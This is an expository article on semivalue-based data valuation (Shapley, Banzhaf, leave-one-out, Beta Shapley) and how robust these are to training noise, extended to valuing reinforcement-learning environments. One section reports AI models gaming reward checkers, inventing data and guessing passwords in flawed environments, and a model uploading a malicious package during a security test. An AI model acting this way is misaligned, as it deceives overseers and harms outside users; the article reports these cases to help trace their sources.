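# Banzhaf values and other semivalues for valuing training data when training is random

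## How training data and environments are given values

Data valuation assigns each part of a training set a number that measures its contribution to the trained model. Model builders use these numbers to find mislabelled or harmful examples, decide what further data to collect, and pay the data's suppliers. The standard methods come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players achieve together, and most require training the model many times on different subsets of the data.

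Training usually involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The scores given to the data also vary between runs, which may change how the data is ranked. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, argued that the Banzhaf value, a score from game theory, is less affected by this randomness than the more familiar Shapley value.

The value of training data always depends on the setting. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines the setting by a fixed training set, a learning algorithm, and a score for the trained model. In its example, 1,000 patients each supply a medical history and a heart-disease diagnosis, a small neural network is trained on these records, and the score is its accuracy on other patients. The value of one patient's record then depends on the kind of model, the disease it predicts, and the other records in the training set, since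 a record that nearly duplicates another adds little.

In the vocabulary of game theory, each unit under valuation is a *player*, and there are $n$ of them. A *coalition* $S$ is a subset of the players on which someone trains a model. The *utility* $U(S)$ is the number measured on that model, such as its test accuracy. The *marginal contribution* of player $i$ to a coalition without $i$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins:

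$$U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S).$$

A player can also be a group of data points. Ghorbani and Zou also valued 22 British health centres for their contribution to predicting cancer, treating all the patients at each centre as one player. The Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but the ages of sick and healthy patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this mismatch hurt the model.

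### From many marginal contributions to one number

A player can join $2^{n-1}$ different coalitions of the others, and its marginal contribution may differ in every one. The simplest value looks at only one of them. With $N$ for the set of all players, the *leave-one-out value* is

$$\phi_{\text{loo}}(i)=U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Leave-one-out needs only $n+1$ training runs, one with all $n$ players and one without each player. Its weakness shows when two players are exact copies and either is enough, because removing one changes nothing and both get a value of zero.

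Other values average over many coalitions. A *semivalue* is a weighted average in which the weight depends only on how many players the coalition holds. In the notation of Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*,

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_{|S|}\,[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)],\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}p_s=1.$$

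The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of size $s$, so the second equation makes the weights add up to one. The named values differ only in $p_s$:

| Value | Weight $p_s$ on each coalition of size $s$ |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $1$ if $s=n-1$, otherwise $0$ |
| Shapley | $\dfrac{1}{n}\dbinom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$ |
| Banzhaf | $\dfrac{1}{2^{n-1}}$ |

The *Shapley value* gives every coalition size the same total weight. If players arrive in random order, a player's Shapley value is the average change in utility when it arrives. The player is equally likely to arrive in any position, so the coalition it joins is equally likely to be any size.

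The *Banzhaf value* gives every coalition the same weight, so most of its weight falls on coalitions of middling size, which far outnumber very small or very large ones. This is equivalent to flipping a fair coin to decide whether each other player is in the coalition. With 101 players, about 96 per cent of the coalitions a given player could join contain between 40 and 60 of the other 100. The Shapley value puts only about 21 per cent of its weight on those sizes.

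The coin need not be fair. If each other player joins independently with inclusion probability $w$, the average marginal contribution is a *weighted Banzhaf value*. Setting $w=1/2$ gives the ordinary Banzhaf value and $w=1$ gives leave-one-out. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, proved that these are the building blocks of the whole family. Any semivalue that applies one consistent rule to games of every finite size has weights

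$$p_s=\int_0^1 w^s(1-w)^{n-1-s}\,d\xi(w)$$

for exactly one probability distribution $\xi$ over inclusion probabilities. The Shapley value corresponds to the uniform distribution: first draw $w$ at random between 0 and 1, then toss a coin with that bias for each of the other players.

### The axioms, and why a ranking can do without one of them

Game theorists usually justify a value by the rules it obeys. Four of them single out the Shapley value:

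- **Linearity.** The value computed from a weighted sum of two utilities is the same weighted sum of the two values. If the utility is accuracy averaged over test questions, a player's value is its average value over the questions.
- **Dummy player.** A player that adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition has value $c$.
- **Symmetry.** Two players that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them have equal values.
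- **Efficiency.** The values of all players sum to $U(N)-U(\varnothing)$, the gain from using everything over using nothing.

Semivalues keep the first three and drop efficiency. Dubey and colleagues also require monotonicity, which means that if adding players never lowers the utility, no player may have a negative value. This requirement rules out negative weights.

The Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are all linear and symmetric, and all give zero value to players that never matter. Only efficiency separates the Shapley value from the other semivalues. Ghorbani and Zou incorrectly state that the first three conditions determine the Shapley formula up to a constant, and they reject the leave-one-out value for failing these conditions, although it meets all three.

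Whether to require efficiency depends on the use. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, wanted to divide profits fairly among people who contribute data, so the shares should add up to the total profit. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, object that machine learning is seldom like this. Test accuracy is not money to be divided, and someone looking for bad data needs only the order of the players. Multiplying every Shapley value by three breaks efficiency but doesn't change that order.

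The rescaling argument shows that values can keep the same ranking without satisfying efficiency. But semivalues don't all rank data the same way, since the Banzhaf value is not just a rescaling of the Shapley value. Dropping the efficiency axiom therefore means choosing the weights by some other criterion, and Wang and Jia propose tolerance of noise.

### Where the values came from

The two main values began as answers to different questions. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, asked how much power a single vote carries in an assembly such as the new United Nations. According to Felsenthal and Machover's history in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), Penrose assumed that all the other voters vote at random and measured how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. That excess is half the probability that the voter is decisive. The probability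 of being decisive is now called the Banzhaf value of a voting game.

Penrose's work was forgotten. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value for cooperative games in 1953, and a year later he and Martin Shubik applied it to voting. In 1965 John Banzhaf, a lawyer concerned with the American principle of "one person, one vote", independently arrived at Penrose's idea. He counted the voting combinations in which a voter can change the result. James Coleman, apparently unaware of Banzhaf, took a similar approach in 1971. He objected that the Shapley approach treats a vote as a division of spoils among the winners, whereas a vote usually decides whether the group will act.

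Felsenthal and Machover describe the two ideas as power over the outcome and power as an expected share of a fixed prize, and they trace decades of confusion to mixing them up. For example, people often rescaled Banzhaf values to sum to one. Suppose a motion needs three votes to pass and only three of four members have a vote. Each of the three is decisive with probability 1/4. If the fourth member also gets a vote, that probability rises to 3/8, but the rescaled value falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

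Dubey, Neyman and Weber developed the general theory of values without the efficiency axiom in 1979 and published it in 1981. They presented semivalues as measures of a player's prospects in a game, and treated the Shapley value as the one suited to fair division. The Shapley value was still the first semivalue used in machine learning. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits its first use for valuing data to two 2019 papers, one by Ghorbani and Zou and the other by Jia and colleagues.

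### Training environments as players

The same mathematics applies when the players are environments rather than data points. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. An *environment* is a task or family of tasks together with the setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a mock website. A *rollout* is one attempt from start to finish. A *reward checker*, which may be a test program or another model, scores the rollout, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. A *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, which affects, for example, the order of the tasks and the actions the model tries.

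Reward checkers have gaps that models learn to exploit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that flaws in some of its computer-use environments had made the intended solution unavailable, and that the model in training sometimes responded by inventing data or guessing large numbers of passwords. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute recount a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that models which learned to cheat their reward checkers also became misaligned more broadly.

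A developer that finds an unwanted behaviour in a finished model would like to know which environment taught it. Sometimes the behaviour leaves a distinctive trace that points to the source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style favoured outputs with them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited. OpenAI could therefore identify the reward as a likely source without retraining a model without it.

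While training Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of a few environments meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. Some, for instance, made a task impossible and rewarded the model only if it stopped and was honest about it. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was "within the run-to-run variance we had seen in the past", and employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5. In a misconfigured security test, one of those Anthropic regularly runs before a release, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

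Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, though it found no single root cause. In a follow-up, it continued training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of such environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The original comparison amounted to a leave-one-out value for a bundle of environments, based on one training run with the bundle and one without. The run without it also used a changed reward that penalised needless clarifying questions, so even a clear difference would not have isolated the environments' effect.

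### A worked example without noise

Suppose there are four training environments, A, B, C and D, and the utility is the rate of some bad behaviour after training, so a higher value means a larger contribution to that behaviour. The rate is zero with none of the four. A adds 0.10 whatever else is present. B, C and D together add 0.40 when all three are present and nothing otherwise, so the rate with all four environments is 0.50.

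A's marginal contribution is 0.10 to every coalition, so every semivalue gives it 0.10, as the dummy-player axiom demands. For B there are eight coalitions to consider:

| Coalition without B | Rate without B | Rate with B | Marginal contribution | Leave-one-out weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
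| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| A, C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| A, D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| A, C, D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Only the last two rows matter:

- Leave-one-out: $1\times0.40=0.40$.
- Shapley: $\left(\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac14\right)\times0.40=\tfrac13\times0.40\approx0.133$.
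- Banzhaf: $\left(\tfrac18+\tfrac18\right)\times0.40=\tfrac14\times0.40=0.10$.

C and D have the same values as B by symmetry. The Shapley values sum to 0.50, the whole rate, while the Banzhaf values sum to 0.40 and the leave-one-out values to 1.30.

The pattern comes from the inclusion probabilities. B makes a difference only if C and D have both joined, which happens with probability $w^2$, so its weighted Banzhaf value is $0.40\,w^2$. This equals B's leave-one-out value at $w=1$ and its Banzhaf value at $w=1/2$. Averaging $0.40\,w^2$ over all $w$ between 0 and 1 gives B's Shapley value. B ranks behind A when $w$ is below $1/2$.

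The methods disagree about whether B matters more than A, even though nothing in this example is random. For deleting one environment from the full set, leave-one-out is the better guide, because deleting B lowers the rate from 0.50 to 0.10, while deleting A lowers it only to 0.40. The Banzhaf value instead measures B's average effect when the rest of the mix is chosen at random, so being steadier under noise doesn't make it the right value for every decision.

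### Four kinds of variation that go by the name of noise

In practice nobody sees $U(S)$ exactly. Wang and Jia suggest defining it as the average utility over all the randomness of training, which a single run only approximates. If the measured utility is $\widehat U(S)=U(S)+\varepsilon(S)$, linearity gives

$$\phi(i;\widehat U)=\phi(i;U)+\phi(i;\varepsilon),$$

so the error in a player's value is the same weighted average, applied to the disturbances.

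*Seed noise* is the variation in utility between training runs on the same coalition, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $\sigma=0.05$ in the example. A leave-one-out estimate for A subtracts one run's utility from another's, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2\times0.05\approx0.07$ around the true 0.10. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one such estimate in thirteen will make A look harmless or beneficial. Wang and Jia isolated seed noise by valuing the same small photographs five times, changing only the training seeds. The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings from different runs had almost nothing in common.

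Reinforcement learning adds *rollout noise*, which comes from the finite number of rollouts used to train or score the model. A bad-behaviour rate of 0.50 estimated from 1,000 independent test rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.016, even if the model is fixed. More test rollouts reduce this scoring noise but not the variation between trained models, which only repeated training can average out.

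*Sampling error* arises because a study trains only some of the coalitions. Four environments have 16 coalitions, but forty have about a trillion. To estimate B's Banzhaf value, a study can draw coalitions of the other three environments at random and average B's marginal contributions. Each draw yields 0.40 with probability 1/4 and otherwise zero. After twelve draws, which take up to 24 training runs, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value of 0.10, even without seed noise. A single draw would be exact for A, because A's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition. Wang and Jia tested their estimation method without seed noise, using ten synthetic data points and deterministic training, so that they could compute the exact values and attribute every error to the choice of coalitions.

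The last kind of randomness comes from which other data happen to be in the set. Kwon and Zou hold one data point fixed, treat all the others as random draws from a population, and examine how much the point's marginal contribution varies from draw to draw. They find that the signal generally weakens relative to this variation as coalitions grow, and recommend giving small coalitions more weight. Random seeds did not contribute to the variation because, as Wang and Jia note, Kwon and Zou trained with deterministic logistic regression, like most earlier researchers. *Beta Shapley* therefore reduces a different kind of noise from the one *Data Banzhaf* is designed to resist.

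The difference matters in practice for environments. If the developer had never built D, B's value would be zero under every semivalue, however many seeds and coalitions the study covered. That isn't an error if the developer is asking what its actual four environments did to its model, because the set is given, but it is an error if the developer wants to know whether B will do harm in next year's mix.

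## The argument that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise

Wang and Jia compare semivalues by the smallest change in the utilities that can make two players swap places in the ranking. They prove that, for pairs of players that differ clearly enough at every coalition size, no other semivalue tolerates a larger change than the Banzhaf value.

### The gap between two players

Take two players, $i$ and $j$. Subtracting one semivalue from the other cancels every coalition that holds both players or neither. What remains is

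$$\phi(i)-\phi(j)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}q_{|S|}\,[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})],\qquad q_s=p_s+p_{s+1}.$$

Each bracket compares a model trained on $S$ and $i$ with one trained on $S$ and $j$. The weight has two parts because $U(S\cup\{i\})$ appears twice, once when $i$ joins $S$ and once when $j$ joins $S\cup\{i\}$.

The weights of the $2^{n-2}$ coalitions $S$ without $i$ and $j$ add up to one, so the gap is a weighted average of the change in utility when $i$ replaces $j$. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest $S$, the Shapley value gives each coalition size a total weight of $1/(n-1)$, and the Banzhaf value gives each coalition a weight of $1/2^{n-2}$. Any error that depends only on coalition size cancels, because the two models in a bracket come from coalitions of equal size.

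### Distinguishability and the safety margin

If two players barely differ, the slightest noise can swap them under any semivalue. Wang and Jia therefore consider only pairs that the true utilities separate clearly. A pair is *τ-distinguishable* if putting $i$ in place of $j$ raises the utility by at least $\tau$ on average at every coalition size:

$$\binom{n-2}{s}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=s}[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})]\ \ge\ \tau\qquad\text{for } s=0,\dots,n-2.$$

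Individual coalitions may still favour $j$, as long as the average at each size favours $i$. Because the weights $q$ add up to one, the gap between the two players is then at least $\tau$ under every semivalue. Since this minimum is the same for all semivalues, they differ only in how strongly noise can move the gap.

Let $\varepsilon(S)$ be the error in the utility of coalition $S$. Wang and Jia measure the total error by its Euclidean norm over all $2^n$ coalitions, $\|\varepsilon\|=\sqrt{\sum_S\varepsilon(S)^2}$. The *safety margin* of a semivalue is the smallest total error that can reverse the order of some τ-distinguishable pair or make the pair's values equal. This is a worst-case definition, which allows for an adversary who knows the utilities and the semivalue and puts the errors where they do the most damage.

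Such an adversary would lower the utility of coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$, and raise the utility of those that contain $j$ but not $i$. The gap changes by

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}q_{|S|}\,[\varepsilon(S\cup\{i\})-\varepsilon(S\cup\{j\})].$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this change. It states that if one multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, the sum cannot exceed the product of the lists' lengths. One list here holds the errors. The other holds the coefficients, in which each $q_{|S|}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The change is therefore at most $\|\varepsilon\|\sqrt{2\sum_S q_{|S|}^2}$, and the adversary reaches this limit by making each error proportional to its coefficient. Cancelling a gap of $\tau$ takes a disturbance of

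$$\|\varepsilon\|=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\sum_S q_{|S|}^2}}.$$

The most robust semivalue has the smallest sum of squared weights. By Cauchy-Schwarz again, weights with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, as they are in the Banzhaf value. When the weights are unequal, the adversary can change the gap a lot with small errors in a few coalitions.

### The size of the margins

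The published margins are

- leave-one-out: $\tau$;
- Shapley: $\tau\,(n-1)\Big/\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{s}^{-1}}$;
- Banzhaf: $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$.

For $\tau=1$ they come to:

| Players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.41 | 8 |
| 20 | 1 | 13.0 | 512 |

With four players, the Shapley value is almost as robust as the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value's margin is 1.8 times the Shapley value's with eight players and 39 times with twenty.

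All the published figures are too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because the printed proof counts each squared coefficient once instead of twice. With two players, suppose $i$ alone gives a utility of 0.30 and $j$ alone gives 0.20, so $\tau=0.10$. Lowering the first by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 makes them equal. That disturbance has length $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}\approx0.071$, which is less than the published margin of 0.10. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so the comparison between them still holds.

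Some other sets of weights tolerate as much noise as the Banzhaf value. The proof only requires $p_s+p_{s+1}$ to be constant, and Wang and Jia acknowledge that weights alternating between odd and even coalition sizes also meet this condition. They set such weights aside because there is no reason for odd and even sizes to count differently. The Shapley value for three players has alternating weights of this kind (1/3, 1/6 and 1/3).

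These ties don't affect rankings. The gap between two players depends only on the sums $q_s$, so any semivalue that ties with the Banzhaf value gives every pair of players the same gap, and therefore the same order, as the Banzhaf value.

A stricter definition of a semivalue removes the ties when there are four or more players. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, require that adding a player that contributes nothing leaves everyone else's value unchanged. One tied rule for three players counts only marginal contributions to coalitions of exactly one other player. Li and Yu show that no four-player rule with non-negative weights extends it and meets this requirement. Dubey and colleagues proved that, under this definition, the weights come from a probability distribution over inclusion probabilities. If $q_s$ is constant and there are four or more players,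 that distribution must have mean 1/2 and variance zero, which leaves only the Banzhaf value.

### The effect of noise on the values themselves

A companion result concerns the values instead of their order. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of a semivalue is the smallest number for which

$$\|\phi(U)-\phi(\widehat U)\|\le L\,\|U-\widehat U\|$$

always holds, where $\phi(U)$ is the list of all $n$ values and $\widehat U$ is the disturbed utility. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest constant of any semivalue, $L=1/2^{n/2-1}$. With four players this is 0.50.

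The same calculation gives $\sqrt{2/n}$ for the Shapley value and $\sqrt{n+1}$ for leave-one-out, or 0.71 and 2.24 with four players. The Shapley constant comes from the efficiency axiom, because any error in $U(N)-U(\varnothing)$ carries over in full to the sum of the values, however many other coalitions the developer trains. For leave-one-out, an error in the one run with all the players affects every player's value.

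Wang and Jia rely more on the safety margin, because semivalues can differ in scale. In the four-environment example of the previous section, B's value is 0.40 under leave-one-out and 0.10 under Banzhaf, so an error of 0.05 matters more to the Banzhaf value.

### Random noise instead of an adversary

The margin also has a simple meaning for ordinary random noise. Suppose a developer trains every coalition once, and the runs have independent seed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimated gap between two players then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2\sum_S q_{|S|}^2}$. If the true gap is $\tau$, it lies

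$$z=\frac{\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{2\sum_S q_{|S|}^2}}$$

standard deviations from zero, which is the corrected safety margin divided by $\sigma$.

With four players, $\tau=0.10$ and $\sigma=0.05$, this z-score is 1.41 for leave-one-out, 2.68 for Shapley and 2.83 for Banzhaf. If the noise follows a bell curve, the pair comes out in the wrong order in about one in 13, 270 and 430 studies respectively. Leave-one-out does worse partly because it orders the pair using only two of the sixteen runs, while the other values use eight. If the developer ran eight runs on the two coalitions that leave-one-out uses, it would also reach 2.83.

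The theorem's conclusion therefore also holds without an adversary, when the noise is random, independent between runs and equally large in every coalition. Wang and Jia simulated this case on their ten synthetic data points. They added independent bell-curve noise to the accuracy of each coalition's model and compared the resulting rankings with the true ones. The Banzhaf ranking was the most stable.

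### When the signal changes with coalition size

The most restrictive premise is that player $i$ leads player $j$ by at least $\tau$ at every coalition size. Environments A and B from the earlier example do not satisfy it, because B matters only alongside C and D.

| Other environments present | Rate with A | Rate with B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
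| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C, D | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

A contributes more than B to the small coalitions and B contributes more to the largest, so the pair is not τ-distinguishable in either direction for any positive $\tau$. The same is true of A with C and A with D. B, C and D are interchangeable, so no pair among them is τ-distinguishable either, and the theorem does not apply to any pair in the example.

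The order of robustness among the three values is also reversed for A and B. The gap in B's favour is 0.30 under leave-one-out, 0.033 under Shapley and zero under Banzhaf. With one run per coalition and $\sigma=0.05$, leave-one-out would put A ahead of B in about one study in 90,000, and the Shapley value in nearly one in five. The Banzhaf value would put A ahead half the time, since the two have equal Banzhaf values. Leave-one-out has the noisiest estimate of the three, but it compares the two environments only where they differ most.

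Real data can behave similarly. Kwon and Zou plotted the marginal contributions of correctly labelled and mislabelled points against coalition size on eleven datasets. The two groups' contributions were far apart in small coalitions but "similar or even reversed" in large ones. The premise fails if the order reverses, and if the groups are merely close it holds only for a tiny $\tau$, which shrinks the guarantee. The theorem doesn't account for the larger differences at other sizes, which a semivalue with unequal weights could use.

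Wang and Jia required the same minimum at every size because computing a margin that depended on the actual utility function would mean knowing the utility of every coalition, and a developer who knew that would have nothing left to estimate.

### What the total disturbance measures

The Banzhaf margin and the length of an ordinary disturbance both grow exponentially with the number of players. If each coalition's utility has an error of typical size $\sigma$, the vector of errors over all $2^n$ coalitions has length about $\sigma\,2^{n/2}$. This exceeds the corrected Banzhaf margin whenever $\sigma$ is more than about $0.35\,\tau$, whatever the number of players.

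In the four-player case with $\tau=0.10$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the typical disturbance is 0.20 and the corrected margin is 0.14, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. Even so, random noise would reverse the pair's order only once in 430 studies. The figure of 512 for twenty players reflects noise spread over about a million coalitions, more than any developer could train, and doesn't mean that each run can be 512 times as noisy.

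The theorem is also about exact values, whereas real studies sample a small fraction of the coalitions. Wang and Jia left sampling out because different semivalues have different estimation methods, so a margin for estimated values would depend on both the semivalue and the estimation method.

The Banzhaf value's advantage also depends on measuring noise by its Euclidean length. Suppose instead that the adversary may shift each coalition's utility by up to $\delta$, with no limit on the total. The weights $q$ add up to one, so the gap can move by at most $2\delta$ under any semivalue, and all semivalues, including the Banzhaf value, have the same margin of $\tau/2$. Euclidean length suits independent noise, which partly cancels when averaged over many runs. It is less suitable for a systematic error, such as a faulty test that favours every coalition containing a particular player.

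### Worst-case or noise-specific?

Wang and Jia give three reasons for a worst-case definition. First, the distribution of training noise is hard to derive even for very simple models. For example, when a one-parameter model is trained by gradient descent from a random starting point, its validation error follows a generalised chi-squared distribution, which has no convenient formula. Second, measuring the noise is impractical, because each of the exponentially many coalitions may have its own distribution. Third, the source of the noise may be unknown, since hardware faults, software bugs and deliberate attacks can also alter scores. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even against an attacker who knows how it works.

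The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one can compare semivalues by the variance of the gap between two players' values without knowing the full distribution. Semivalues are linear in the utilities, so this variance depends only on the variances and covariances of the utilities. The second reason is stronger, because with $n$ players there are still $2^n$ variances and many more covariances. Wang and Jia say that their threat model may be too strong when the source of the noise is known, and they call for definitions based on the noise that training actually produces.

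The third reason has the most force for disturbances that aren't random, such as a change in the utility itself. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued 100 training points from each of eight datasets twice, once using accuracy and once using the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. They compared the two rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On the Titanic passenger data, the correlation was 0.94 for Banzhaf and −0.19 for Shapley. On seven of the datasets, Banzhaf was the steadiest of the three values tested, but on the eighth, Pol, its correlation was 0.40 and Shapley's was 0.67.

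The safety margin doesn't explain this pattern. Tamine and colleagues attribute the Titanic result to mid-sized coalitions, where different measures of performance agree best and where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, varied the treatment of small coalitions. Banzhaf rankings were comparatively stable because the Banzhaf value gives those coalitions little weight. Leave-one-out gives them none, so this change wouldn't affect it, even though it has the smallest safety margin.

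Li and Yu responded to the call for a noise-specific definition. In their model, each player contributes one random factor to a coalition's error when present and another when absent, and the error is the product of all $n$ factors. Three numbers then describe all the noise: the variance $a$ of a player's factor when absent, the variance $b$ of its factor when present, and the covariance $c$ between the two. The error in a coalition of size $s$ has variance $a^{n-s}b^s$, so the noise grows with coalition size if $b$ is larger than $a$ and shrinks if $b$ is smaller.

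Their measure of robustness is entropy, which describes how uncertain the list of values is. They look for the semivalue whose entropy is smallest in the worst case, over all noise distributions with the given variances and covariances. If $c$ is smaller than both $a$ and $b$, the answer is a weighted Banzhaf value with inclusion probability

$$w^*=\frac{a-c}{a+b-2c}.$$

The best inclusion probability is 1/2, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, only if $a=b$, which makes every coalition equally noisy. With $a=1.5$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0$, larger coalitions are less noisy and the best inclusion probability is 0.75. Wang and Jia's simulation with ten data points gave every coalition the same noise, so its result agrees with both theories.

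Li and Yu's result contradicts the broader reading of Wang and Jia's theorem, that the Banzhaf value is the best choice whatever the noise. It does not contradict the theorem itself, which concerns an adversary with a fixed total disturbance. Li and Yu call their own noise model idealised, and a developer has to estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ before using it. Their criterion also does not account for how far apart the true values are. If every coalition is equally noisy, it selects the Banzhaf value for the four environments, even though that value cannot separate A from B.

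## Choosing coalition sizes by their signal and noise

Wang and Jia's theorem treats all coalition sizes alike. In practice, a player's effect (the signal) often shrinks as coalitions grow, and the noise may change too. Kwon and Zou chose weights to suit the changing signal, and Li and Yu chose weights to suit the changing noise. Both methods implicitly set how likely the other players are to be present.

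### Semivalues as mixtures of weighted Banzhaf values

The mixture formula of Dubey and colleagues follows from their requirement that adding a player that contributes nothing leaves the other values unchanged. The newcomer splits each old coalition $S$ into two, one with the newcomer and one without, and their weights must add up to the old weight. With $p^{(n)}_s$ for the weight when there are $n$ players,

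$$p^{(n)}_s=p^{(n+1)}_s+p^{(n+1)}_{s+1}.$$

Let $m_k$ be the weight on the coalition of all other players when there are $k$ of them. These weights determine all the rest. With two other players, for example, the pair has weight $m_2$, each player alone has weight $m_1-m_2$, and the empty coalition has weight $1-2m_1+m_2$.

These weights must be nonnegative for any number of players. By a classical theorem, the sequence $1,m_1,m_2,\dots$ meets all these conditions only if $m_k$ is the average of $w^k$ over some probability distribution $\xi$ on the numbers between 0 and 1, and only one distribution fits. Every other weight is then the average of $w^s(1-w)^{n-1-s}$ over the same distribution. For each fixed $w$, these expressions are the weights of a weighted Banzhaf value, so every semivalue that meets the requirement is a mixture of weighted Banzhaf values. The Shapley value is the uniform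 mixture, with $m_k=1/(k+1)$.

Many authors use "semivalue" more broadly, without that requirement. Carreras and Puente (2017), in *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values*, fix the set of players and require only non-negative weights that depend on coalition size and add up to one. Wang and Jia also use the word in a broad sense. Kwon and Zou's definition is broader still, because it omits monotonicity and so allows negative weights. Li and Yu reserve "semi-value" for the strict sense and call the broader class "probabilistic values".

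A semivalue in the wide sense need not be a mixture. For example, the previous section's three-player rule, which counts only marginal contributions to coalitions of one other player, equals twice the Banzhaf value, minus half the leave-one-out value, minus half the marginal contribution to the empty coalition. Carreras and Puente recall that any $n$ different weighted Banzhaf values can be combined in this way to give every semivalue for $n$ players, if negative multiples are allowed.

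### Beta Shapley and the fading signal

Beta Shapley draws the inclusion probability from a beta distribution, with density proportional to $w^{\beta-1}(1-w)^{\alpha-1}$. The weight on each coalition of size $s$ is

$$p_s=\frac{B(s+\beta,\;n-1-s+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},\qquad B(x,y)=\int_0^1 t^{x-1}(1-t)^{y-1}\,dt.$$

The average inclusion probability is $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, so raising $\alpha$ moves weight to small coalitions and raising $\beta$ moves it to large ones. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value. Raising both parameters equally concentrates the distribution around 1/2 and approaches the Banzhaf value. With 200 data points the weights are as follows:

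| Value | Average number of other points present | Weight on coalitions of 150 or more others |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 11.7 | almost none |
| Beta(4,1) | 39.8 | 0.4% |
| Shapley, or Beta(1,1) | 99.5 | 25% |
| Beta(1,4) | 159.2 | 68% |
| Beta(1,16) | 187.3 | 99% |

Kwon and Zou's case for small coalitions compares signal with noise for one fixed data point among randomly drawn others. Let $\Delta_j$ be the fixed point's average marginal contribution over all coalitions that have $j$ members once it joins. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the size of its mean divided by its standard deviation. For large $n$, the variance is approximately

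$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_j)\approx\frac{j^2\zeta_1}{n},$$

where $\zeta_1$ measures how much the identity of a single other point changes the expected marginal contribution. Each other point belongs to about a fraction $j/n$ of the coalitions, so an unusual point shifts the average by $j/n$ times its own effect. The variances of about $n$ such independent shifts add up to the formula.

The signal usually falls as coalitions grow. When the utility is a log-likelihood, for instance, the marginal contribution shrinks roughly as one over the square of the coalition's size. Kwon and Zou therefore expect the signal-to-noise ratio to fall as well.

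The formula alone doesn't prove this, because $\zeta_1$ also depends on $j$. If another point's influence, relative to the signal, shrinks as $1/j$, the ratio stays constant. The theorem also requires $j$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, which is only about 22 when $n=500$. The evidence for larger coalitions comes from experiments with 500 points, in which the ratio generally fell with size in a simulated regression task, a simulated classification task and four real datasets.

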